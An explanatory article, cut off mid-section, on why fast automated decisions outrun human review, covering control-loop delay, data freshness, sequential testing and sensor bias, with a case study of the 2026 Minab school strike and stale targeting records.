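# Fast automated decisions: giving machines the right information and keeping people informed

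## What makes an automated decision fast?

A fast automated decision takes effect before a person could notice, understand and change it. Computers make such decisions when they trade shares, hold an aircraft steady, brake a car or send new settings to thousands of servers. Some armed forces use software to help choose targets, and AI agents (language models that act through software tools) run commands and send messages that nobody reads first. All of these systems act on inputs, meaning anything a system treats as true when it decides, such as a sensor reading, a database record, a message, a configuration file or a piece of text. If an input to a fast decision is wrong, the resulting mistake takes effect before anyone can check it.

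The definition is a comparison, so no fixed number of seconds separates fast from slow. With the clock starting at the decision, a decision is fast when

$$t_{\text{effect}} < t_{\text{notice}} + t_{\text{understand}} + t_{\text{change}}$$

A chess grandmaster takes about 650 milliseconds just to realise that her king is in checkmate, and in many activities the fastest anyone can notice such a cue and physically react is about one second. Johnson, Zhao and colleagues (2012), in *Financial black swans driven by ultrafast machine ecology*, took both figures from earlier research and looked for the same limit in share prices. They collected 18,520 sudden moves that lasted under 1.5 seconds, each with at least ten price ticks in one direction and a change of more than 0.8 percent. Moves longer than a second followed a statistical pattern called a power law, but the pattern broke down as they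 added shorter and shorter moves. They interpret this as people dropping out of the market at about one second and leaving it to machines. That is plausible but not established, since they had no data on who made the trades. They also invite other explanations.

The minimum time needed to understand a decision can be very long. A decision that takes effect in ten minutes is still fast if working out what it means takes an hour.

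Automated decisions can escape human review because each one is too quick or because there are too many of them. On the London Stock Exchange, trading firms race to trade on prices that have just gone out of date. Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill (2021), in *Quantifying the High-Frequency Trading "Arms Race"*, found that these races most commonly last 5 to 10 millionths of a second, which is too short for any number of reviewers to intervene. An AI agent that runs one command every twenty seconds is slow enough for a person to watch, but a reviewer who needs a minute per command can check only a third of them. The number of reviewers needed is the number of actions per minute times the minutes each review takes, so a thousand such agents would need three thousand reviewers. Similarly, an automatic tool for configuration updates can write and send out more changes than its operators can read.

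In the London data, the actions are both too many and too quick for people to follow. The sample contained 2.2 billion messages over 43 trading days in the autumn of 2015, according to *The Race to Exploit Stock Price Differences between Exchanges*, a summary from the US National Bureau of Economic Research. That is about 51 million messages a day. Reading them at one second each would take nearly 1,800 people working eight hours a day. More staff or checks on a sample can help when there are too many actions, but not when an action is too quick.

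### One turn of a control loop

Many fast systems use a control loop, a repeating cycle in which a system measures, decides, acts and measures the result. Adaptive cruise control, which keeps a car at a distance from the car ahead, is a simple example because it needs only the car's own speed, the speed of the car ahead and the distance between them. A speedometer and a radar typically supply these, according to *Understanding Collective Stability of ACC Systems* (2025). Most such systems try to keep a constant time gap, which is the time the following car would take to cover the distance between the two cars at its current speed. The safety standard ISO 15622 gives time gaps of 0.8 to 2.2 seconds.

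Suppose the car is doing 30 metres per second and the driver has chosen a gap of 1.5 seconds. The system first measures: 46 metres to the car ahead, which is doing 28 metres per second. Then it estimates, because raw radar echoes are noisy and software has to work out which echo is the car ahead and which is a road sign. Then it decides, using a rule. The standard one, which *Calibrating microscopic car following models for adaptive cruise control vehicles* (2020) fits to real cars, looks like this when both gains are positive numbers:

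$$a = k_1\,(s - \eta - t_h v) + k_2\,(v_L - v)$$

Here $a$ is the acceleration, $s$ the measured distance, $\eta$ the distance the car would keep in a standing queue, $t_h$ the chosen time gap, $v$ the car's own speed and $v_L$ the speed of the car ahead. With $\eta$ at 5 metres, the target distance is 50 metres and the measured distance is 46, so the car is 4 metres too close. It is also going 2 metres per second too fast.

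How hard the car brakes depends on the gains $k_1$ and $k_2$, which set how strongly it responds to a given measured error. With illustrative gains of 0.1 and 0.5, the sum is −0.4 − 1.0 = −1.4, so the car brakes gently at 1.4 metres per second squared. Doubling both gains raises this to 2.8 for the same readings. Braking changes the distance, and the next measurement reflects that change together with whatever the car ahead has done in the meantime.

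The chosen time gap and the gains are also inputs, but they are stored as settings rather than measured by a sensor. A wrong setting causes errors on every pass through the loop until somebody corrects it, whereas a bad radar reading affects only one pass, or a few, depending on how the software smooths its estimates.

Loop time is the time from a change in the world to the system's action on it. For one commercial cruise control it was about 1.1 seconds, a result of their own earlier tests that Makridis, Mattas and colleagues (2020), in *openACC. An open database of car-following experiments*, report. In the example above the cars are closing at 2 metres per second, so after 1.1 seconds the true distance is more than 2 metres shorter than the one in the calculation. (How old the newest data are is a separate quantity, the age of information, which the next section takes up.)

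Starting the clock late makes a system look faster than it is. *Triage Before Fine-Tuning* (2026) describes tests of DriveVA, a large AI driving model, on a real vehicle with a deadline of 1.2 seconds. While the vehicle was parked, the model's median computing time met the deadline. When the vehicle was moving and timing ran from the exposure of the camera frame to the finished plan, the median was 1.50 seconds and every plan was late. Moving data between parts of a system can also take up much of the time. In *A Faster and More Reliable Middleware for Autonomous Driving Systems*, He and Shi (2025) measured an average of 522 milliseconds from perception to decision on a full-size automated vehicle, of which 369 were spent passing messages between parts of the software. At 40 miles per hour, the vehicle travels more than 9 metres in 522 milliseconds.

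Engineers want short loops partly because delay limits how strongly a loop can respond to errors. The simplest loop corrects at a rate of $k$ times the measured error, using a measurement $\tau$ seconds old. The error dies away only if $k\tau$ is below $\pi/2$. Above that, each correction overshoots by more than the one before. Halving the delay therefore doubles how strongly the loop can safely respond.

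Real systems can fail suddenly as delay grows. In experiments that added delay to driving models, *Multi-Resolution End-to-End Deep Neural Network for Optimizing Latency-Accuracy Tradeoff in Autonomous Driving* (2026) reports success rates of about 92 to 100 percent with up to 100 milliseconds added. At 200 milliseconds, success fell to between 0 and about 8 percent, with collisions in at least 83 percent of cases. This drop is specific to the models tested. He and Shi's vehicle had an average delay of more than half a second, so 200 milliseconds is not a general limit for cars.

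The average delay can also be misleading, because a loop that usually runs on time may occasionally run very late. A drone stays level by running a control loop hundreds of times a second. In *Scheduling Analysis of UAV Flight Control Workloads on PREEMPT_RT Linux*, Giacomossi, Tomasic and colleagues (2026) timed such a loop on a small computer under heavy load, with one cycle due every 4 milliseconds. In one configuration of ordinary Linux, the computer started the task 0.14 milliseconds late on average, but the worst delay in 10,000 cycles was 9.4 milliseconds, longer than two cycles. A real-time version of Linux, with the task at top priority, kept the worst delay under 0.23 milliseconds. The team simulated the drone and measured only the timing, so the experiment doesn't show whether a real drone would have fallen.

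### How the times compare

Trading systems make some of the fastest automated decisions. For orders that react to new market data, Deutsche Börse's *Insights into Trading System Dynamics* (2025) gives a minimum of 2,787 nanoseconds between the data going out and an order coming in. The exchange's own equipment sets this minimum. In the busiest products, about ten firms respond in under 2,830 nanoseconds. Some of them start to send an order when the first bit of a data packet arrives, up to 100 nanoseconds before they can read the price and quantity in it. If the packet turns out to be uninteresting, they change the address on the order while they are still sending it, so that the exchange's switch discards it.

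Miller's *Nonlinear Dynamic Inversion Baseline Control Law* gives the length of one computing frame on a NASA F/A-18 test aeroplane, and *All You Need for Object Detection* (2025) lists how often common car sensors deliver a reading. Some of the times below cover one computing cycle or one reading, which is only part of a loop time, while others run from the event to the decision.

| System or person | What the time covers | Time | Source |
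|---|---|---|---|
| Trading system | Market data out to order in, minimum | 0.0028 ms | Deutsche Börse |
| Trading firms in London | Most common length of a race | 0.005–0.01 ms | Aquilina and colleagues |
| Drone, staying level | One turn of the loop | 2–5 ms | Giacomossi and colleagues |
| F/A-18 test aeroplane | One computing frame | 12.5 ms (pitch, roll); 25 ms (yaw) | Miller |
| Car sensors | Interval between readings | Camera 17–33 ms; radar 33–100 ms; lidar 50–100 ms | *All You Need for Object Detection* |
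| Automated car | Perception to decision, mean | 522 ms | He and Shi |
| Chess grandmaster | Realising that the king is in checkmate | about 650 ms | Johnson and colleagues |
| Person | Noticing a cue and reacting, at the quickest | about 1,000 ms | Johnson and colleagues |
| Adaptive cruise control | Response to the car ahead | about 1,100 ms | Makridis and colleagues |
| Large AI driving model | Camera exposure to finished plan, median | 1,500 ms | *Triage Before Fine-Tuning* |

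Two of the machines are slower than the person. An alert driver who sees brake lights ahead can react sooner than a cruise control with a loop time of 1.1 seconds, so its decisions are not fast for her. They are fast for a driver who is looking elsewhere and learns that something is wrong only from what her own car does, because her reaction, which takes about a second at best, starts only after the car has acted. A later section covers how long drivers and pilots take to react in an emergency.

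### Wiener's argument of 1960

*Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (Wiener, 1960) argues that people cannot always correct a machine in time, even though they built it. Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics (the study of control and communication in animals and machines), accepted that people can eventually understand any machine. But within a limited range machines act much faster than people, so even a machine no more intelligent than its makers may finish its task long before they understand how it did so. People can still criticise the machine, but "such criticism may be ineffective until long after it is relevant". Wiener's example is a car that hits a wall before the driver can react to the danger and stop.

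Wiener also pointed out that human action is itself a feedback loop, and that the power to change a machine's course is no use to someone who lacks the information to know when to use it. He compared such a person to a patient with locomotor ataxia. The patient's muscles and the nerves that drive them may be healthy, but he no longer gets signals from his muscles and tendons about what position he is in and whether he is about to fall, so he can't stand up. This might look like paralysis, but strengthening his legs wouldn't help, just as a bigger stop button wouldn't help an operator who can't tell when to press it.

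The driver at the wall gets her information too late, while the ataxic patient never gets his. Another of Wiener's examples shows that missing information can do damage even when the process is slow. A bottle factory set to produce as much as possible makes bottles slowly enough for a clerk to count them, but the unsaleable stock ruins the owner before he learns that he should have stopped six months earlier.

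Arthur Samuel, the IBM engineer who wrote the checkers program, replied in *Science* that September. He argued that a machine is not a genie and has no will, and that any intentions it seems to have are those of its programmer, "as specified in advance" (reprinted in Today in Science History's *Science Quotes by Arthur L. Samuel*). In later comments on Wiener's earlier paper *The Future of Automatic Machinery*, Samuel praised it as level-headed and contrasted it with the 1960 paper. His objection has some force against Wiener's claim that machines show originality, but it doesn't answer the argument from speed, which doesn't depend on originality. A cruise control with a wrong number in its settings does exactly what someone specified in advance, before that person can see the mistake.

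### In the loop, on the loop, out of the loop

With a human in the loop, a person must approve each action before it happens, so the time she takes to decide is part of the loop time. If too many actions need her approval, she either delays them all or approves some she hasn't read.

With a human on the loop, the system acts by itself while a person watches and can intervene. Drivers using cruise control do this, as did Miller's test pilots, who could switch off the experimental flight software at any moment and return the aeroplane to its standard controls. A single frame of 12.5 milliseconds was too short for a pilot to judge, but the pilots could feel how the aeroplane flew over a longer stretch. They reported that it was sluggish in pitch, and the flight data confirmed this. Being on the loop works when trouble builds slowly enough for the person to feel it and act in time.

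A human out of the loop either isn't watching the machine or can't intervene in time. She contributes only beforehand, by setting the machine's rules and limits. Wiener's best-known warning is about this case: if people cannot interfere with a machine once it has started, they had better be quite sure that the purpose they put into it is the one they really want.

One person can hold two of these positions at once. A trader who watches her firm's system, ready to stop it, is on the loop for the afternoon's trading as a whole but out of the loop for any single order, because each order reaches the exchange within microseconds.

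## What information does a fast decision need?

A trader who can't judge each order before it reaches the exchange depends on her system having the right inputs when it acts. Inputs must be relevant. For example, a cruise control needs the distance to the car ahead in its own lane, not to a lorry in the next lane. Inputs must also be accurate and recent, because a reading of 46 metres that was correct a second ago may be wrong now. New readings must arrive often enough for the system to detect changes between one action and the next.

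Engineers can rarely improve every aspect of a machine's information at once. Suppose each radar reading has a random error of about 1 metre, and a new one arrives every 100 milliseconds. Averaging nine readings cuts the random error to a third of a metre, because it shrinks with the square root of the number of readings. But the nine readings are on average 400 milliseconds older than the newest one. A car approaching a stationary obstacle at 30 metres per second covers 12 metres in that time, so the average varies less than a single reading but is much less accurate. Tracking software avoids most of this error by also estimating speed and adjusting the old readings for movement since they were taken, which works as long as nothing brakes or swerves.

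The trading firms that start sending an order before they can read the price give up accuracy for speed. They can do this only because they can still have the order discarded.

### How old is the newest data?

Age of information is the time since the newest data held by the system was true of the world. It is not the time since the data arrived, or since somebody last opened the record. If $u(t)$ is the moment at which the newest reading was true, the age at time $t$ is

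$$\Delta(t) = t - u(t)$$

If a sensor makes a reading every $T$ seconds, and each reading takes $D$ seconds to reach the part of the system that decides, the age of the latest available reading rises from $D$ to $D + T$ before the next one replaces it. The mean age is $D + T/2$. With $T$ and $D$ both at 100 milliseconds, the mean age is 150 milliseconds and the maximum is 200. A car travelling at 30 metres per second will have moved 4.5 metres on average since the reading it is using was made, and 6 metres at most.

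A faster sensor reduces only $T$. He and Shi's automated vehicle had a delay of more than half a second. A camera taking 30 pictures a second would add about 17 milliseconds to the mean age, and doubling its rate would save about 8 milliseconds out of nearly 540. Most of the delay came from passing messages between parts of the software, so speeding that up could save much more time.

How old data can be and still be useful depends on how quickly the thing it describes changes. If a system can tolerate an error of 1 metre in the position of something moving at 30 metres per second, it can use data up to 33 milliseconds old. For things that change rarely and all at once, such as the use of a building, age instead raises the chance that the record is completely wrong. If 1 percent of buildings changed use each year (an invented figure), any single ten-year-old record would probably still be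 right, but someone acting on 1,000 of them would be relying on roughly 96 wrong records.

### When more updates make the data older

Kaul, Yates and Gruteser (2012) showed in *Real-Time Status: How Often Should One Update?* that sending updates more often keeps data fresher only up to a certain rate, beyond which it makes the data older.

In their simplest case, a sensor sends updates at random moments over a link that handles one update at a time, in order of arrival. The time to handle an update is also random, with a mean of $1/\mu$. The load $\rho$ is the fraction of the time that the link is busy. The mean age at the receiving end is then

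$$\bar{\Delta} = \frac{1}{\mu}\left(1 + \frac{1}{\rho} + \frac{\rho^2}{1-\rho}\right)$$

The middle term is the average gap between updates, which is large when the sensor sends few of them. The last term comes from queueing, and it explodes as the load approaches 100 percent, because each new update has to wait behind older ones that nobody needs any more. For a link that takes 10 milliseconds per update on average, the formula gives these ages:

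| Load | Updates per second | Mean age |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10 | 110 ms |
| 53% | 53 | 35 ms |
| 90% | 90 | 102 ms |
| 99% | 99 | 1,000 ms |

The receiver has the freshest data when the link is busy about 53 percent of the time. Running the link close to 100 percent would carry the most data, and sending almost nothing would give each message the shortest delay because an empty link has no queue, but both would leave the receiver with older data. The exact optimum depends on the queue (it is about 63 percent if every update takes the same time to handle), but it still lies between these two extremes.

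One remedy is to throw old updates away. In *Status Updates Through Queues*, also from 2012, Kaul, Yates and Gruteser analysed a link on which a new update interrupts whatever the link is sending. With the same random handling times, the queueing term disappears, and the mean age at 99 percent load falls from 1,000 milliseconds to about 20. But if each update needs the same fixed time, constant interruptions can stop nearly all of them from getting through. Throwing updates away also makes sense only for status reports, where the newest replaces the rest. A system can't ignore an instruction to sell 100 shares because a later instruction has arrived.

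### Scoring an answer against the present

A vision program has a similar problem, because the scene changes while it computes. Researchers usually test such a program by showing it a picture, waiting as long as it takes, and comparing its answer with that same picture, so the delay doesn't affect the score. In *Towards Streaming Perception*, Li, Wang and Ramanan (2020) instead kept the video running and, at every frame, compared the program's latest finished answer with where the cars and pedestrians were in that frame. A program therefore scores lower if it reports where a cyclist was half a second ago and she has since moved, even if that position was correct at the time.

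The most accurate detector tested needed about 0.7 seconds per frame, and its score fell from 38 (out of 100) on the usual test to about 6 on the paper's test. Very fast detectors missed too much. Programs of middling speed and accuracy did best, helped by tracking and by forecasts of where objects would be next. Sometimes a program did better by waiting for the next frame than by starting at once on one that was already partly out of date.

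Later work builds the forecast into the detector. In *Real-Time Object Detection for Streaming Perception* (2022), Yang and colleagues trained a detector to report where each object would be in the next frame instead of the current one. That suits a program whose delay is always about one frame, but delays vary with the load on the computer. *Transtreaming* (2024) therefore predicts several future frames at once and uses the prediction that matches the moment the computation ends. *Are We Ready for Vision-Centric Driving Streaming Perception?* (2023) extends the test to locating objects in three dimensions. Its ranking of the models changes with the computing power available, so accuracy scores from the usual test are a poor guide to choosing a model for a car.

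Timing DriveVA on a moving vehicle extended the same approach to planning. Forecasting helps a late system only with things that continue as they were, so a forecast from old frames will miss a child who has since run out from behind a parked van.

### How many bits does control need?

Every controller also needs a minimum amount of information to work, however well designed it is. Some quantities double at every step unless something corrects them, roughly as the tilt of a balanced pole does. If a controller can only narrow such a quantity to a range of width $L$, that range doubles to $2L$ one step later. One bit of information, the answer to a yes-or-no question such as "is it in the upper half?", cuts the range back to $L$.

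So one bit per step only offsets the doubling of the range. If a small disturbance also adds $w$ to the range at each step, the uncertainty grows without limit and the controller eventually loses control of the pole. With two bits per step, the controller can cut the doubled range to a quarter, so the new width is $L/2 + w$, which settles at $2w$ over repeated steps. This system therefore needs more than one bit per step.

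The data-rate theorem generalises the example. For a linear system, the link between sensor and controller must carry $R$ bits per step, where

$$R > \sum_{|\lambda_i| \ge 1} \log_2 |\lambda_i|$$

Each $\lambda_i$ is the factor by which one independent part of the system's state grows in a step if left alone. A factor of 2 adds one bit per step to the minimum rate, a factor of 4 adds two, and a part that shrinks on its own adds nothing. A controller can keep the state within bounds if the data rate is above this minimum, but not if it is below. Nair and Evans (2004) proved a version of this result for systems with random disturbances in *Stabilizability of Stochastic Linear Systems with Finite Feedback Data Rates*.

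The minimum information rate is often very low. The tilt of a metre-long pole with its weight at the top initially grows at a rate of about 3.1 per second, so balancing it requires at least about 4.5 bits per second. A camera pointed at the pole delivers millions of bits per second, but only those about the growing part of the state count towards the theorem's minimum. A detailed picture of the wall behind the pole may contain none of them. For a single machine with good sensors, the hard part is usually getting the right few bits in time.

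Information is less useful the later it arrives. If a quantity doubles at every step, a fixed delay of three steps doesn't raise the minimum data rate needed to control it, but the controller has eight times as much uncertainty when it acts. Sending more detail can therefore make decisions worse, because a larger message takes longer to send and process.

### Waiting for more evidence

A system can collect several readings before acting instead of relying on the newest one. *Sequential Tests of Statistical Hypotheses* (1945), by the statistician Abraham Wald, gives a method for deciding when to stop collecting. The method adds up the evidence after each observation and stops as soon as the total is strong enough to choose between two hypotheses, so the number of observations isn't fixed in advance.

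Suppose a car's sensor gives a signal that averages 0 when the road is clear and 1 when there is an obstacle, with random noise that has a standard deviation of 1. A single reading can't settle the matter, since the two ranges overlap heavily. Each reading $x$ adds $x - \tfrac{1}{2}$ to a running total, which is the logarithm of how much more probable that reading is with an obstacle than without one. The system decides "obstacle" when the total passes an upper limit and "clear" when it passes the matching negative limit. If the acceptable error rate is $\alpha$ in both directions, the limits are

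$$\pm \ln\frac{1-\alpha}{\alpha}$$

For an error rate of 5 percent, the limits are ±2.94. Each reading moves the total half a unit on average in the correct direction, so the system needs about 5 readings (5.3 after allowing for occasional wrong answers). For an error rate of 0.1 percent, the limits are ±6.91 and the average is about 14 readings, so making errors fifty times rarer takes less than three times as many readings. A test with a fixed number of readings would need 11 for the 5 percent error rate and 39 for the 0.1 percent rate. The averages of 5.3 and 14 are slightly too low because Wald's approximation ignores how far the last reading overshoots the limit. Wald and Jacob Wolfowitz later proved that no other test with the same error rates needs fewer readings on average.

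With one reading every 100 milliseconds, 5.3 readings take about half a second and 13.8 take about 1.4 seconds. A vehicle moving at 30 metres per second travels 16 metres in the shorter time and 41 metres in the longer. Whether the lower error rate is worth the extra 25 metres depends on how much harm a delay or a mistake would do, which is discussed in a later section.

The arithmetic assumes that the readings are right on average, which is false if the sensor has a bias, a constant difference between its readings and the true value. Suppose the sensor reads 0.6 too high. On a clear road its readings now average 0.6, so each one adds 0.1 to the total on average, moving it towards "obstacle". With the limits for 5 percent errors, Wald's formulas predict that the system will be wrong on a clear road about 64 percent of the time, after about 8 readings. With the stricter limits, the system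 waits for about 41 readings and is more confident in its decision, but that decision is wrong about 80 percent of the time.

A bias below 0.5 would do less harm. On a clear road, the total would still drift in the right direction, so taking more readings would eventually lead to the correct decision. But the system can't determine from these readings whether the bias is that small. Taking more readings of the same kind reduces random error but doesn't change the bias.

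### Information that does not exist yet

Wald's test also assumes that the fact to be found already exists. Susser (2022), in *Decision Time*, points out that for many judgments about people it doesn't exist yet, or at least nobody could observe it. His main example is software that removes abusive posts. It can classify a post in the split second between someone clicking "post" and others seeing the message. But the post's meaning may depend on what people write next.

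In one hypothetical case, a message reads as a death threat, but later posts show that the two people are friends and that the recipient had tricked the sender into going to a surprise party. Those posts didn't exist when the decision was made, so no better sensor or larger model could have found them. Knowing who the people are may not help either. A slur can be friendly between two people who both claim it as their own, but one of them may not have said publicly that it applies to him.

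Susser accepts that waiting isn't a complete solution. Friends leave a lot unsaid, so the explanation may never appear in writing. The decision can also destroy the evidence. If the software deletes half of an argument, nobody finds out whether it would have ended in agreement. And some messages that look like threats are real, so companies want to act before anyone reads them.

Driving above the speed limit for one second is enough for a ticket, and a camera can establish it from a moment's data, but creditworthiness depends on a record of payments over years. Susser argues that checking more often improves judgments like the speed camera's but turns the lender's into a different kind of judgment, in which every slip has an immediate effect and people have less time to put it right. Very frequent inputs can cause a system to miss the longer pattern it was supposed to judge.

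### The school at Minab

In Susser's examples, the deciding information comes too late, but at Minab, in southern Iran, it had existed for years. On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US war with Iran, two Tomahawk missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school there and killed more than 150 people, at least 123 of them children. These figures come from *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026), a Bloomberg report published in the Los Angeles Times. Straight Arrow News gives two other counts, Amnesty International's of 156 dead, including 120 children, and Iranian state media's of at least 168 children and 14 teachers.

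The site's history is the best-established part of the story because it doesn't depend on anonymous officials. Satellite images from 2013 show the school building and a base of Iran's Revolutionary Guard in one compound. Images from 2016 show a fence between them and a separate entrance to the school. The Associated Press also concluded from satellite images and public maps that builders had fenced off and converted part of the base, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). By 2018 the school had brightly painted walls, a football pitch and play markings on the ground. A Reuters investigation cited by Military Times found that the school also had its own website.

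What happened inside the US military is much less certain. The US has not publicly accepted responsibility. In March, an unnamed official told NPR that a preliminary assessment had found the US at fault (Michigan Public, 2026). UN investigators said in September that there were reasonable grounds to conclude that the strike was a war crime, and that the US had failed to do everything feasible to verify the target. The Pentagon hasn't published its own inquiry, so nearly everything known about how the school became a target comes from anonymous accounts of that inquiry. By mid-October, officials intended to hold the report back until after the November elections at the earliest, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*.

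According to those people, the US targeting database still listed the site as a Revolutionary Guard facility. If so, the listing had been out of date since some time between 2013 and 2016, at least nine years before the strike. In 2019, an intelligence analyst noticed the changes and recorded them in a digital tool. The tool was not connected to the official database the military uses to develop targets, and the analyst's remark never reached commanders, Bloomberg reported in June (*U.S. analyst’s missed remark surfaced in inquiry into deadly Iran school strike*, Los Angeles Times, 2026). Others reviewed the building several more times over the following years, but nobody updated the database.

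The same article cites a New York Times report that targeting officials were using seven-year-old images. Those images would date from about 2019, when the fence, the painted walls and the pitch were already there. If both reports are right, the images were recent enough to show a school, but the label attached to them was out of date.

The main database, MIDB, dates from the 1980s, and people often have to type in changes by hand. In 2020 the US Government Accountability Office called it "unable to meet current needs". Its replacement is years behind schedule. Outdated records were already a problem in the mid-2010s, when some of the targeting data for Syria turned out to be 10 or 20 years old.

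In July, CNN reported a more serious allegation: senior commanders had bypassed warnings that intelligence about potential targets was badly out of date. Two of CNN's sources said the commanders did this for "expediency", in the rush to supply targets at the start of the war. According to *Culisele atacului american*, from the Romanian channel Antena 3 CNN, the warnings appeared in a system for developing targets, and a senior officer had to approve a flagged site before it could go on the target list. The military had thousands of records to update and began with mobile targets and the sites that seemed most dangerous to US forces, such as missile positions. That order made some sense because a missile launcher can move overnight, but it left many fixed sites with information more than ten years old.

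These accounts are hard to reconcile. CNN's sources describe warnings that commanders saw and overrode. Bloomberg's sources say that some staff at Central Command, which ran the campaign, expected their software to flag stale information, which suggests that it didn't. The two accounts may concern different people or different programs, but there is no way to know without the inquiry's report.

US forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the attack on Iran, or about one every 86 seconds. In earlier conflicts, staff spent hours preparing a list of proposed targets. Before this attack, they did much of that work in several minutes with Palantir's Maven Smart System, which combines more than 150 kinds of data, officials told Bloomberg for its September article in the Los Angeles Times. By comparison, when the US began updating several thousand old target records for North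 Korea in 2017, it took more than a year to bring the critical information up to date. The decisions about Iran took days rather than milliseconds, but they count as fast here because the target list was ready long before anyone could have checked the information behind it.

Several people could still have stopped the strike, but all of them apparently started from the same record. According to The New Indian Express's summary of the Bloomberg report, analysts, lawyers and commanders reviewed the target, and confidence in its military classification stayed high at every stage. Ten reviewers who rely on one wrong record can all repeat its error, just as ten readings from a biased sensor share the same bias. Central Command's team for preventing civilian harm might have examined the site differently, but the Pentagon had cut the team from ten people to one, and nobody from it reviewed the school.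 Bloomberg reported that it is unclear whether such a review would have been enough.

How much AI was to blame is disputed. The officials who described the inquiry to Bloomberg listed overreliance on AI among the causes (a later section covers why people rely on automated advice). Palantir denies that its software was at fault. A spokesperson said that there is no evidence against the software in this case, and that the company is not responsible for the data that goes into Maven or for spotting weaknesses in the intelligence. A person familiar with the matter said that after the strike, Palantir added functions to Maven that re-examine the intelligence behind a target and look for reasons to disqualify the target. The additions suggest that the software could have done more checking before the strike, though they don't show that the earlier version was defective.

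Former military officials told the news site Semafor that "Humans — not AI — are to blame", because people had maintained the stale data that went into Maven. Military Times quotes this alongside a similar view from Ihor Matviyuk, who runs a Ukrainian drone company and has no inside knowledge of the strike. He thought the missiles had almost certainly hit the coordinates they were given, and that the problem was how close the school was to a military site. Nothing in the public reporting shows that an AI system chose the school by itself.

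The mistake probably began with human error, as some people argue, since an outdated label would have been just as wrong in a paper file. Human error is a weaker explanation for why nobody caught the mistake, because compressing hours of work into minutes removed time in which somebody might have looked at a recent picture. Still, more time might not have saved the school. Reviewers had looked at the building several times in the years before the war, without that time pressure, and left the record unchanged.

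## What does a control loop do with a wrong reading?

At Minab, a wrong record led to one irreversible act. A control loop, by contrast, acts on its readings repeatedly, and each action changes what it measures next. The harm from a faulty sensor can therefore range from slight to severe, depending on the kind of error and how strongly the loop responds to it.

### Bias

Suppose an air conditioner that can heat and cool has a target of 20 degrees. On a cold day, the room would settle at 10 degrees without it. For every degree the thermometer reads below 20, the air conditioner supplies enough heat to warm the room by $K$ degrees, where $K$ is the gain. The thermometer has a bias and reads 2 degrees too high.

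With $K = 1$, the room settles at 14 degrees. The thermometer then reads 16, which is 4 below the target, so the machine supplies 4 degrees of warming. Adding that to 10 gives 14. With $K = 9$, the room settles at 17.2 degrees. The thermometer then reads 19.2, which is 0.8 below the target, so the machine supplies nine times 0.8, or 7.2 degrees of warming.

The general rule takes two lines of algebra. Let $x$ be the room's true distance from the target, $d$ the distance there would be without the machine (here −10), and $b$ the bias (here +2). The machine responds to $x + b$, the distance the thermometer shows, so

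$$x = d - K(x + b)$$

and collecting the terms in $x$ gives

$$x = \frac{1}{1+K}\,d \;-\; \frac{K}{1+K}\,b$$

The loop cuts the outside disturbance to a share $1/(1+K)$ and passes a share $K/(1+K)$ of the bias into the result.

| Gain | Share of the cold that remains | Share of the bias that passes through | Room with a correct thermometer | Room with the biased one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% | 15.0° | 14.0° |
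| 9 | 10% | 90% | 19.0° | 17.2° |
| 99 | 1% | 99% | 19.9° | 17.9° |

The two shares always sum to one. If the room is 3 degrees too cold and the thermometer reads 3 degrees too high, the reading is on target, so the machine does nothing and the room stays 3 degrees too cold, whatever the gain. The loop's responses to the cold and to the bias must therefore cancel, so the share of the cold it removes must equal the share of the bias it lets in. The machine gets a single number, and a fault in the thermometer can alter that number in the same way as a change in the room. A loop that corrects real changes more fully therefore also follows its sensor's errors more closely.

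High gain is still the better choice on the cold day, because 10 degrees of cold matter more than 2 degrees of bias. On a mild day, when the room would settle at 19 degrees by itself, the machine with a gain of 9 cools it to 18.1. The room is already too cold at 19 degrees, so switching the machine off would help.

Even with a correct thermometer, the machine with a gain of 9 stops at 19 degrees. Engineers usually remove this remaining error with integral action, in which the controller keeps increasing its output while the reading is below the target and reducing it while the reading is above. The output can stop changing only when the reading is exactly 20. With the biased thermometer, the room is then at 18, off by the full bias, while the display shows 20.0. With a gain of 9 and no integral action, the display would have shown 19.2, and someone might have wondered why.

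Some loops behave this way without any integral action in the controller, because the process itself accumulates changes. In the cruise control from the first section, braking changes the car's speed, and any difference in speed from the car ahead accumulates as a change in distance. The car stops adjusting only when the rule gives zero acceleration. If the radar reads 5 metres too long, a car that should follow at 50 metres settles at 45, where the radar reads 50. A bias in another input can have the same effect. If the radar reads the speed of the car ahead 1 metre per second too high, the rule gives zero acceleration only when the distance is short by $k_2/k_1$ metres, which is also 5 metres with the gains used earlier.

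### Delay

A late reading was correct once, but it can still make a loop swing back and forth with growing force. Suppose a drone has to hover over one spot, and its controller sets its sideways speed to $k$ times its measured distance from the spot. With a gain of 5 per second, a drone 1 metre to the right flies left at 5 metres per second and slows down as it gets closer. If the readings are $\tau$ seconds old, the drone's position $x$ follows

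$$\frac{dx}{dt} = -k\,x(t - \tau)$$

When the drone reaches the spot, the controller is still using a reading from before the drone got there. The drone flies past and keeps going left until readings taken to the left of the spot start to arrive.

The limit of stability is the delay at which these swings neither shrink nor grow. A steady swing is fastest as it crosses the centre, a quarter of a cycle after its furthest point. The controller commands the highest speed when it receives the largest reading, which is the one from the furthest point. If that reading arrives exactly a quarter of a cycle late, the commanded speed matches the swing at every moment, and the swing sustains itself. For a swing of size $A$ at $\omega$ radians per second, the top speed is $A\omega$ and the highest commanded speed is $kA$, so $\omega = k$. A quarter of a cycle then lasts $\pi/(2k)$ seconds. The loop is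 stable only if

$$k\tau < \frac{\pi}{2}$$

which is the rule the first section gave. At a gain of 5 per second, the limit is about 0.31 seconds.

The drone's behaviour changes well before the delay reaches the limit. With a delay below about 0.07 seconds, the drone flies to its spot without overshooting. At 0.2 seconds, it overshoots, but each swing is about half the size of the one before. At 0.4 seconds, each swing is about 38 percent larger than the last, so the swings nearly double over each 1.5-second cycle of two swings. They grow until the drone reaches its top speed or hits something.

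Raising the gain to stop the swings makes them worse, so an engineer can raise it only so far, even with a perfect sensor. Unlike a bias, too much delay is usually easy to notice, because the drone visibly swings while the air conditioner with the biased sensor holds steady at the wrong temperature.

### Noise and single spikes

Random errors partly cancel, because the next reading is as likely to be wrong in the other direction. Suppose a controller removes a fraction $g$ of the measured error in each cycle, and each reading has an independent random error with standard deviation $\sigma$. After one cycle, the true error is $(1-g)$ times the old one, minus $g$ times the new noise. Variances of independent errors add, so once the loop has settled, the variance $V$ of the true error satisfies

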